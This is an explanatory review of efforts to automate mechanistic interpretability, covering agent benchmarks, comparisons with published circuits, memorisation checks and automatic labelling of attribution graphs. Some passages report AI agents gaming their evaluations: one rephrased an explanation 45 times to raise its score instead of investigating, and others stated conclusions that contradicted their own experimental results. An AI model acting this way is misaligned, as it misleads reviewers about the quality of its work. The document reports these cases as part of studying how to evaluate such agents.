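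When a component's output was correlated with the answer, Gemini often assumed that the component caused the answer. It had the best description score on the small networks and by far the worst on Llama, so a model's ranking on AgenticInterpBench may not predict how well it explains natural circuits. But ten components from one circuit are too few to establish a new ranking. The reference for Llama is also less certain, because people inferred it from experiments and no program determined it in advance.

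### How natural are the programmed circuits?

Each network in InterpBench performs one small task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues warn that results on their networks may not hold for larger models. They suggest treating the benchmark as a minimum test, because a method that fails on such simple networks is unlikely to work on a language model.

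The training also discourages the backup routes that make natural circuits hard to explain. When the researchers swap a matched component's activation, the output has to change as it does in the compiled network. If a backup head restored the original answer, the network would fail this test. An agent could therefore do well on AgenticInterpBench without recognising a backup head.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce similar programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and searched for a short part that was enough to do the task. They often found a simple program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. But the transformers were small and trained on algorithmic tasks, so the result is only weak evidence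 of how a language model handles ordinary text.

### What can newer models do?

Developers have released stronger models since Khan and colleagues ran their tests. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, which reports a related experiment, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. They then gave the weights, the architecture and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate session of Astra. Neither model could run the network or simulate the game, but each translated the network into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also gave the same explanation of how the network works: two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

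Trained networks were much harder to explain. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, and Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. The Breakout network was unusually easy to read because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Neither kind of network is a transformer, and the tasks weren't identical, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that success on programmed networks will carry over to trained ones. InterpBench's networks fall in between, since they are trained to follow a program.

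Models that can write weights could also supply more test cases with known answers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks. One transformer judges whether a film review is positive, using 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". Tasks like this are closer to ordinary language use than counting letters is, though the networks still follow rules that someone chose.

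Their study includes a test that could be useful for explanations in general. Claude described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session had to rebuild the network from that description. For the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks were all 100% accurate and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Sessions without the description produced networks about 2,000 times as large. The descriptions therefore conveyed how the networks were built as well as what they did.

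Newer agents still have trouble with causal effects in a natural language model. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find which of 131,072 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on how well its chosen features separated texts with the concept from texts without it, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts.

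But when the researchers strengthened the chosen feature to make the model write about the concept, the best agent's features scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts'. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed sensible comparisons but then misread the measurements. The agents were looking for features rather than explaining a circuit, so their scores can't be compared with HyVE's.

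## How do agents compare with published human explanations?

A trained language model has no source program to check explanations against, so researchers' published explanations are the closest substitute. Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could reach the same explanations as six published circuit analyses. The agent scored well, but they found several reasons to distrust the scores.

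### The agent and the six circuits

The agent uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and explains one component at a time. It gets 20 prompts for the task, the component's location and the token position to study, along with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten of the prompts. It can then call four tools: attention patterns, the logit lens, activation patching and a function that shows how a prompt splits into tokens.

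In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, lists three to five possible explanations and chooses experiments to tell them apart. It can write its own prompts, and its instructions require it to use patching so that it doesn't rely on correlations alone. Once it settles on an explanation, it writes a short description of the component's role and the supporting evidence. Claude then reads all the descriptions and groups the components by function, without running any more experiments.

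| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored Objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

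In the acronyms task, the model has to complete "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" with "O". For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, the list here includes 18 of the 26 heads, leaving out the eight backup heads.

Haklay and colleagues measured agreement with the published analyses in three ways. In two of them, a judge model, GPT-5, read a description and picked the published role that fit it best.

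- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components for which GPT-5 picks the right role.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the description of a whole group. If GPT-5 matches a group of four heads to "name mover" and three of them are name movers, the group scores 0.75. The final score is the average over all the groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. Software pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible match, and reports the share that do. If the agent groups heads A, B and C together and leaves D alone, while the paper pairs A with B and C with D, the best pairing matches three of the four heads.

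The judge's task is multiple choice, which makes some circuits easy. In Greater-Than, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the MLP layers, so anyone who knows a component's type can guess its role. For entity tracking, calling every head a "value fetcher" would be right 63% of the time. The two IOI circuits are a harder test because they have more groups of similar size.

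### Why did a single pass do as well?

Haklay and colleagues ran each circuit's analysis three times and repeated the grouping five times per analysis. The agent's average scores were relatively high, but it usually didn't match the published explanations perfectly.

They compared the agent with a simpler "one-shot" system, in which Claude gets a fixed set of results and writes its description straight away. The results come from the same tools, applied to ten of the prompts, with contrasting prompts for patching chosen at random. The one-shot system can't run further experiments or revise its hypothesis. It still did about as well as the agent, which made 6,382 tool calls in total, or about 14 per component.

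The agent's record for head 9.9 in the IOI circuit suggests why. Its initial results already showed the head putting 81–87% of its attention on the correct name and strongly raising that name's probability, which was nearly enough to identify a name mover. The agent then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with a company and a client. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients in social situations and doesn't respond to things like companies.

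The claim about people is probably wrong as a general description, because the published acronyms analysis lists the same head as a "letter mover", which copies capital letters. But GPT-5 only checks whether the description matches a name mover, so an extra claim can be wrong without lowering the score, and a correct one wouldn't raise it. The tie between the two systems therefore doesn't show whether the agent's experiments added knowledge, mistakes or both.

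Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar tie when they tested an agent on sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their baseline was Delphi, software from the research group EleutherAI that shows a language model some activating examples and asks it to describe the pattern. They first checked 50 of Delphi's explanations by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be mainly about the next word, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

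They then built an agent with tools to address these problems. For instance, it could test examples designed to break its hypothesis, or strengthen a feature to see how the model's writing changed. On the same 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, Delphi averaged 83.8%, and interpretability researchers working by hand averaged 67.6%.

The low human scores seem to be largely due to the scoring method, which predicts activations from a description and so favours short, simple rules. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Another human explanation scored below chance, although it had proved accurate when Parkhamchuk and Payne tested it by hand.

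The agent adapted to this scoring. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. In one run, it stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used the tool for strengthening features, because the results didn't improve its score.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that all three methods already score nearly as high as the features allow, because many features may have no clean one-sentence explanation. But they report that a simple script, which tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result, outscored both Delphi and the agent. Delphi and the agent could therefore have scored higher, though higher scores might not have meant better explanations.

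### When the answer key is wrong

Published explanations can also be incomplete or wrong, as the disputed "previous-token" and "value fetcher" labels showed. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 value fetcher heads on 500 prompts. The share of prompts on which a head attended most to the correct object ranged from 2% to 90%. If the label is wrong for some of these heads, an agent that repeats it will score higher than one that describes them accurately. The published analysis also lists head 11.23 under three of its four roles, so two good descriptions of that head could differ.

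Grading an agent only on whether its conclusions match the original paper's can also reward bad research. In the failed IOI replication that Bai and colleagues checked, the agent's conclusion agreed with the original paper but contradicted the agent's own results. They suggest that the agent may have been repeating what it had learned about IOI in training.

### Did Claude already know the answers?

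To check for this kind of memorisation, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it tools or web access. It named the original paper and put 16 of the 18 heads in their correct classes. It made a few mistakes, such as listing two extra heads as duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit, but less accurately. For example, it called two of the duplicate token heads previous token heads and credited the study to Anthropic.

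The agent's ordinary output didn't make it obvious that Claude already knew the published findings. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, and its explanations weren't perfect. An evaluator who looked only for copied phrases or suspiciously high scores could easily have missed the problem. One of the few clear signs came from the one-shot system, which described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

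A model can also guess the explanation of a circuit it doesn't remember. Claude repeatedly said that it didn't recognise the entity tracking circuit, but it still proposed a plausible algorithm that broadly agrees with the published account: link each object to its box, find the box named in the question and copy its contents. Most circuits that researchers have explained perform simple tasks, so there are few reasonable explanations.

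Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude was using the experimental evidence at all. They mixed random noise into the results of every tool on the GPT-2 Small version of IOI:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on each of three other words, including "store", and the shuffled version swaps the values for "Mary" and "store". With α at 0.5, both words get 0.4. With α at 0.8, "Mary" gets 0.22 and "store" gets 0.58. With α at 1, the result is the shuffled version.

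Both systems performed nearly as well as normal at the lower noise levels but much worse once α rose above 0.7. This shows that Claude didn't rely on memory alone, because if it had just recalled "layer 9, head 9", even completely shuffled results wouldn't have affected its performance.

Claude may still have combined memory with evidence. If it knows that the circuit contains name movers, S-inhibition heads and a few other types, it needs only enough evidence to decide which type it is looking at, and heavy noise would disrupt that decision too. At lower noise levels, Claude may have performed well by relying on memory or by comparing several prompts to find the pattern beneath the noise. In the example with α at 0.5, different shuffles would favour different wrong words, while "Mary" would stay high on average.

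A more direct solution is to use circuits that the model can't have read about. Khan and colleagues did this with their small programmed networks, and the paper on their Llama addition circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they tested. The six circuits Haklay and colleagues used are likely to become less useful as newer models are trained on more of the literature. That literature includes their own paper, which reprints the role descriptions for all six.

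### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score an agent's groups of heads without an answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions.

An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The KQ (key and query) weights determine which positions the head attends to, and the OV (output and value) weights determine what information it writes. For each pair of heads, the researchers swap the KQ weights, measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities, and then do the same for the OV weights. They define the distance between the heads as:

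distance = ½ × (√JSD after KQ swap + √JSD after OV swap)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 if the swap changes nothing. If swapping two name movers gives divergences of 0.01 for KQ and 0.04 for OV, their distance is ½ × (√0.01 + √0.04) = 0.15. If swapping a name mover with an S-inhibition head gives 0.16 and 0.36, their distance is ½ × (√0.16 + √0.36) = 0.5.

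The silhouette score then measures how well a set of groups fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.15 and b is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.7. A score near 1 means the head closely resembles its own group, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The researchers average the score over all heads in the circuit.

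They measured the distances on 40 prompts per task and compared four kinds of grouping. The table gives average scores for the agent and the one-shot system, with the best run's score in brackets.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
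| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Greater-Than isn't in the table because the method covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit belong to one published group.

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, so they found some real similarities between heads. The published groups usually scored higher than the systems' averages, most clearly for entity tracking, where even the best run scored far lower. But the published groups for Colored Objects scored only 0.02, about the same as both systems, so by this measure they are a weak standard. For acronyms, the best run of each system scored nearly twice as high as the published groups.

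The researchers also checked whether groupings with higher silhouettes agreed better with the published ones. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of groupings:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, τ was 0.74, so the two measures ranked about 87% of the pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. It was 0.51 for acronyms, 0.38 for entity tracking and 0.32 for Colored Objects.

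For IOI in Pythia-160M, τ was only 0.03. One possible reason is that four of the seven published groups in that circuit contain a single head. By convention, a head alone in its group has a silhouette score of 0, because there are no other members to compare it with.

These correlations are reassuring only if the published groups are right, and the new measure was meant to avoid that assumption. A system that recited the published IOI groups from memory would also do well, since those groups score 0.21. The measure is more useful for choosing between runs. Both systems gave quite different groupings from run to run, and an analyst could keep the most coherent one without a published answer.

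### What swapping can't judge

The biggest limitation is that the silhouette score, like faithfulness, doesn't change if an analyst swaps the descriptions. It can show that certain heads belong together but not what they do, so someone still has to test the descriptions.

Some of the distances may also be misleading. Heads in different layers receive information in different forms, so two heads could do the same job in their own layers and still fail when they exchange weights. Two heads could also seem similar because neither has much effect on the output, or because backup heads compensate for the swap.

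Averaging the KQ and OV distances can also hide an important difference between heads. For a name mover and a negative name mover, swapping the KQ weights might change little while swapping the OV weights changes a lot, and the average would make the two heads look only moderately different. Reporting the two distances separately would show where the heads differ.

Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. For example, it doesn't show whether the agent ran sensible experiments.

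### Checking how the agent reached its answer

Chenhao Tan, a co-author of Bai and colleagues' study, argued in a talk that the main difficulty moved during 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work (Tan, 2025, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*). The automated checker from this work can find faults even when nobody has published an answer.

In one open-ended project, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit for handling unanswerable questions. The checker flagged that ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicted the claim. The human reviewer had noted only that the justification was insufficient. Comparison with published explanations couldn't have caught this mistake, because there was no published circuit to compare it with.

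Checking an agent's process takes more judgement than checking its conclusion against an answer key, and HyVE's raters agreed less about its planned experiments than about its descriptions. Khan and colleagues recommend that agents' failed and incomplete experiments stay visible to human reviewers. A reviewer could then see, for example, that an agent had described a head as a name mover after its patching code crashed, and ask for the test to be rerun.

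## Can the labelling of attribution graphs be automated?

A reviewer can read through an agent's experiments on a few dozen attention heads. But the attribution graph for one short prompt can contain more than a thousand features, and someone has to name and group them before the graph can be used to explain the model's behaviour. Researchers have tried to automate this work with fixed rules, clustering algorithms and language models.

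### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons in an MLP layer often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When they replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

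To study one prompt more closely, they add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on that prompt. They also fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original run. The adjusted network then produces exactly the original output, and the direct influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

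If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, its influence on that feature is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The graph shows each influence as an edge. Software then removes the features and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

The adjusted network could reach the same output by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The two generally agree, with some deviations.

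Labelling also can't explain why the model moved information between words, because the graph holds the attention weights fixed and shows only what information moved. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention.

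### Grouping the features by hand

Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model should answer "Austin". Some features in the attribution graph respond to "Dallas", and others represent Texas, which the prompt never mentions. "Say" features make a particular word or kind of word more likely to come next. Once an annotator has combined related features into supernodes, the graph shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "say Austin".

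In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) count 1,182 features in this prompt's graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B. A published human annotation includes only 21 of them, grouped into five supernodes, so deciding which features to leave out is much of the work.

A feature's role may also be unclear from one prompt. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a feature for that verb. On other prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", always shortly before the word "capital", so it is a "say capital" feature. Patel and colleagues found another feature in the same prompt that responds to "capital", but mostly in passages about loans and raising money. The annotator has to decide whether such a feature belongs in an explanation about cities.

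### Three automatic methods

The table compares the three systems. They differ in the evidence they use and in whether rules or language models make the decisions.

| | Birardi and Paulo | *ADAG* | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Units | Transcoder features | MLP neurons | Transcoder features |
| Evidence for grouping | Activations on test prompts | Influences on and from each neuron | Written descriptions |
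| Grouping | Fixed rules | Clustering algorithm | Language model |
| Naming | Fixed rules | Language models | Language model |

Birardi and Paulo call their method probe prompting. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Software measures every feature's activation on each word of these prompts, then applies four rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

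1. A feature that consistently peaks on one word is a detector for that word.
2. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on grammatical words, such as "is" and "the", is a "say" feature. The software names it after the nearest content word within seven tokens.
3. A feature whose activity is spread over the whole sentence represents a relationship.
4. Nearly all the others are detectors for a concept that covers several related words.

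Features with the same role and name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the rules grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "Say (Austin)".

*ADAG* compares neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the likeliest next tokens. Two neurons are similar if they match on both counts:

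similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

Negative similarities count as zero. If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (0.9) but have very different effects (0.1), their combined similarity is only 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it. On a set of prompts about state capitals, 10.3% of the pairs within clusters had opposite effects with a standard clustering method, compared with almost none with this one.

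The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand; they used 64 for the capitals. Language models then write several descriptions of each cluster's inputs and outputs. Other language models use each description to predict the actual influences, and the software keeps the description that predicts best. A final model shortens the results to a label.

Patel and colleagues use the simplest approach, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. A graph of about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents and one of about 585 costs 61 cents, while manual annotation can take one to two hours.

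### Are the groups as good as human ones?

Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using two tests. In feature detection, a judge model reads a description of a supernode and picks which one of ten feature descriptions matches a member of that supernode. In text detection, the judge picks which five of ten passages activate the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
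|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Human groups | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |

The automatic groups scored as well as the human ones at text detection and better at feature detection. Other judge models gave similar results. But the wrong options in both tests came from features the annotator had left ungrouped. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the wrong options may have fitted their groups equally well. The language model considers every feature, so it has already judged that the ones it leaves ungrouped don't fit, which makes the test easier.

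The comparison also leaves out the human labels. A language model wrote new descriptions for all the groups, including the groups that people made, so the scores measure whether the features in a group belong together but not whether people or software write better labels.

*ADAG* compares an expert's descriptions with a language model's, using eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt. Both worked from the same evidence, and the score was the correlation between actual and predicted influences. On average, they scored about the same for inputs (0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the model), but the model scored higher for outputs (0.812, against 0.648 for the expert). However, the model wrote 20 descriptions per group and kept the one with the highest score, an advantage the expert didn't have.

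To test how well supernodes capture the model's reasoning, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. Their method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Of the other three, it missed a relevant feature in two, and the graph for the third contained no relevant feature.

GPT-5 mini is instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions, but it could have guessed many of these steps. Its input includes the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and it presumably learned in training that Dallas is in Texas. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Suppressing the intermediate supernode made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely.

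Birardi and Paulo used a more demanding intervention, in which they tried to change the model's answer. For each of the 49 other states, they took prompts about that state, suppressed its features and amplified those from the Dallas graph. If the labels are right, the model should now answer "Austin".

| Features amplified from the Dallas graph | States where the answer became "Austin" |
|---|---|
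| Automatic supernodes | 40 of 49 |
| Human supernodes | 38 of 49 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 |
| Human supernodes with their labels shuffled | 0 of 49 |

The last row shows that this test, unlike a faithfulness score, depends on the labels, because they determine which features the software amplifies. Swaps with the human supernodes also amplified far fewer features, an average of 4 compared with 96.5 for the automatic ones. The automatic method supplied the features to suppress in every case, so the comparison covers only the Dallas side.

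### Labels that fit the group but misstate the computation

Anthropic researchers found that a language model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one that works out the last digit and one that estimates the size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts to see whether it would reveal this structure. It produced 1,885 supernodes, of which 65% were named after items in the text, such as "plus sign", and 29% had names that described outputting a number. Only 12, or about 1%, had names that described any arithmetic mechanism.

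On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A judge can easily recognise a "plus sign" feature, but knowing that the model detects a plus sign doesn't explain how it adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a supernode is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful about the computation.

*ADAG* gets closer on addition because it looks at causes and effects across 10,000 sums. Its clusters include "sums near 42", which is active when the answer is around 40 or 140. Other labels, such as "correct diverse addition", wouldn't let a reader predict anything. For 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single cluster left "42" as the top answer. The model may combine many weak rules, so that no single cluster is essential, but this means the interventions can't confirm most of the labels.

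Some labels suggest the wrong effect. The same team studied a prompt in which a rushed user has forgotten which pill to take. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But doubling a cluster labelled "safety refusal trigger" also raised it, to 66%, when the label suggests it should fall. The labels are based on each cluster's effect on the first token of the reply, while the harm rates are based on the whole reply, so a cluster could promote a cautious opening and still lead to bad advice. Doubling the refusal cluster also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 24%, so the result may partly reflect general disruption.

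Birardi and Paulo's swaps revealed similar mistakes in the rule-based labels. When they amplified the "Kansas" features to change a capital to Topeka, the model named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas. The features seem to represent Kansas cities in general. In another swap, they amplified the "company" features for the virtual-reality firm Oculus to make the model name its founder, but it produced "Rift", the firm's headset, because these features represented the product. Both labels would have looked reasonable to someone who read only the activating text.

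### Convincing labels in random networks

A more basic worry is that automatic labelling can succeed even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the random and original models, then had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the yes-or-no test with marked tokens. In many settings, the scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained ones.

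The labels could still be correct, because even a random network turns each token into a consistent pattern. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that token, and a language model can describe it accurately. When the researchers gave the same token a different random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. Features in the random models also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers, where features in the trained models became broader. A high score therefore shows that a feature has a recognisable trigger, but not that the model learned anything interesting.

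However, a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smallest models, but it narrowed in larger models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem by randomising the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or let them move only slightly during training. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The rest of each autoencoder could still learn, so the features weren't purely random. But the result shows that even a causal test needs a baseline, because a good score may not require well-learned features.

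Both studies examined sparse autoencoders rather than attribution graphs, which also show how features influence one another. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues to explain why they compared their supernodes with random features. For each swap, they chose the same number of random features from the same layers, but outside the relevant supernodes. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer.

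| Type of fact | Swaps tried | Labelled features, default settings | Labelled features, best settings | Random features, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This is good evidence that the labels carry information about the model's answers. Random features often removed the original answer but rarely produced the intended one, which suggests that the labelled features do more than disrupt the model. But the highest success rates come from trying seven combinations of supernodes at many strengths for each pair and counting only the best result. The random features were tested over the same range of strengths but with only three alternative sets. The scoring was also lenient, because the right word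 could appear anywhere in the continuation. In one swap counted as a success, "Claude" (Monet) was slightly more likely at first, but the model could still go on to name Georges Seurat.

### Fixed rules or a language model's judgement?

With fixed rules, two analysts who use the same graph and test prompts get the same supernodes. If they disagree with a label, they can trace it to a particular measurement to find out why. The exact cutoffs seem to matter little. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the main cutoffs by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed roles. Their results still depend partly on a language model, because it writes the test prompts.

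The rules are less reliable outside the material they were written for. They use a list of 87 English grammatical words, and when Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt about opposites, the groups made no sense until the two added French words to the list. The rules can also give the same feature unrelated labels in different graphs. This happened to 7.3% of the features shared between graphs about states and 39.7% of those shared between graphs about books, although the books figure may be too high because the software that compared labels handled literary names poorly. Because the rules take names from words in the test prompts, they would probably not produce a good name for something like "the rough size of the sum".

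A language model can adapt its groups to the question. Patel and colleagues' instructions allow it to merge neighbouring southern states into one supernode but keep Texas separate, because Texas is a step towards the answer. This flexibility makes the results harder to repeat. In *ADAG*, for example, a formula produces the clusters and language models label them, and the same cluster is labelled "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another. A reader could draw different conclusions from these two labels.

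Instructions can reduce this variation, but they also add assumptions. Patel and colleagues tell the model to leave grammatical features ungrouped unless grammar is central to the prompt. This makes the graph easier to read, but an annotator studying sentence structure would need different instructions.

The choice of units also affects the result. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the features. On a prompt about Burlington, the transcoder version had a supernode for Vermont, but the neuron version did not. A team that compared two labelling methods on different units could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the methods.

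Automated annotation is already useful for finding behaviours to study. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model choose ten for people to review, two of which were interesting. In one, the model being studied continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and its graph contained features for rivers although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests it had been planning ahead. Wrong labels do little harm in a search like this, because a person checks the results.

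An explanation that others will rely on needs a stricter test. Birardi and Paulo's swaps work with any set of supernodes, so researchers could use them to compare all three methods on the same graphs, with the same units and number of attempts. A language model could propose the labels, and fixed code could then check whether changing each supernode has the effect expected from its label.

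## Can the manual step be made smaller or skipped?

Automatic labels make a circuit quicker to annotate, but someone still has to check that each label describes what its component does. Some researchers have tried to change the task itself by training networks whose circuits are easier to read, training models to describe activations in words, or giving up complete explanations and judging interpretability by its practical results.

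### Training networks that are easier to explain

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron in an MLP layer reads from every dimension of the residual stream, so its behaviour depends on thousands of weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and fewer as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

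The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. They are also much finer-grained than the circuits of attention heads in earlier studies, because each edge is a single weight.

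The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average means the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict an error on prompts unlike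 those used to find the circuit.

People still had to write these explanations. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. That is longer than the one to two hours Lindsey and colleagues reported for reading an attribution graph, but the day included removing leftover nodes and testing the descriptions with activation patching. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to automate some of this work by explaining one weight at a time. It reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

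### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

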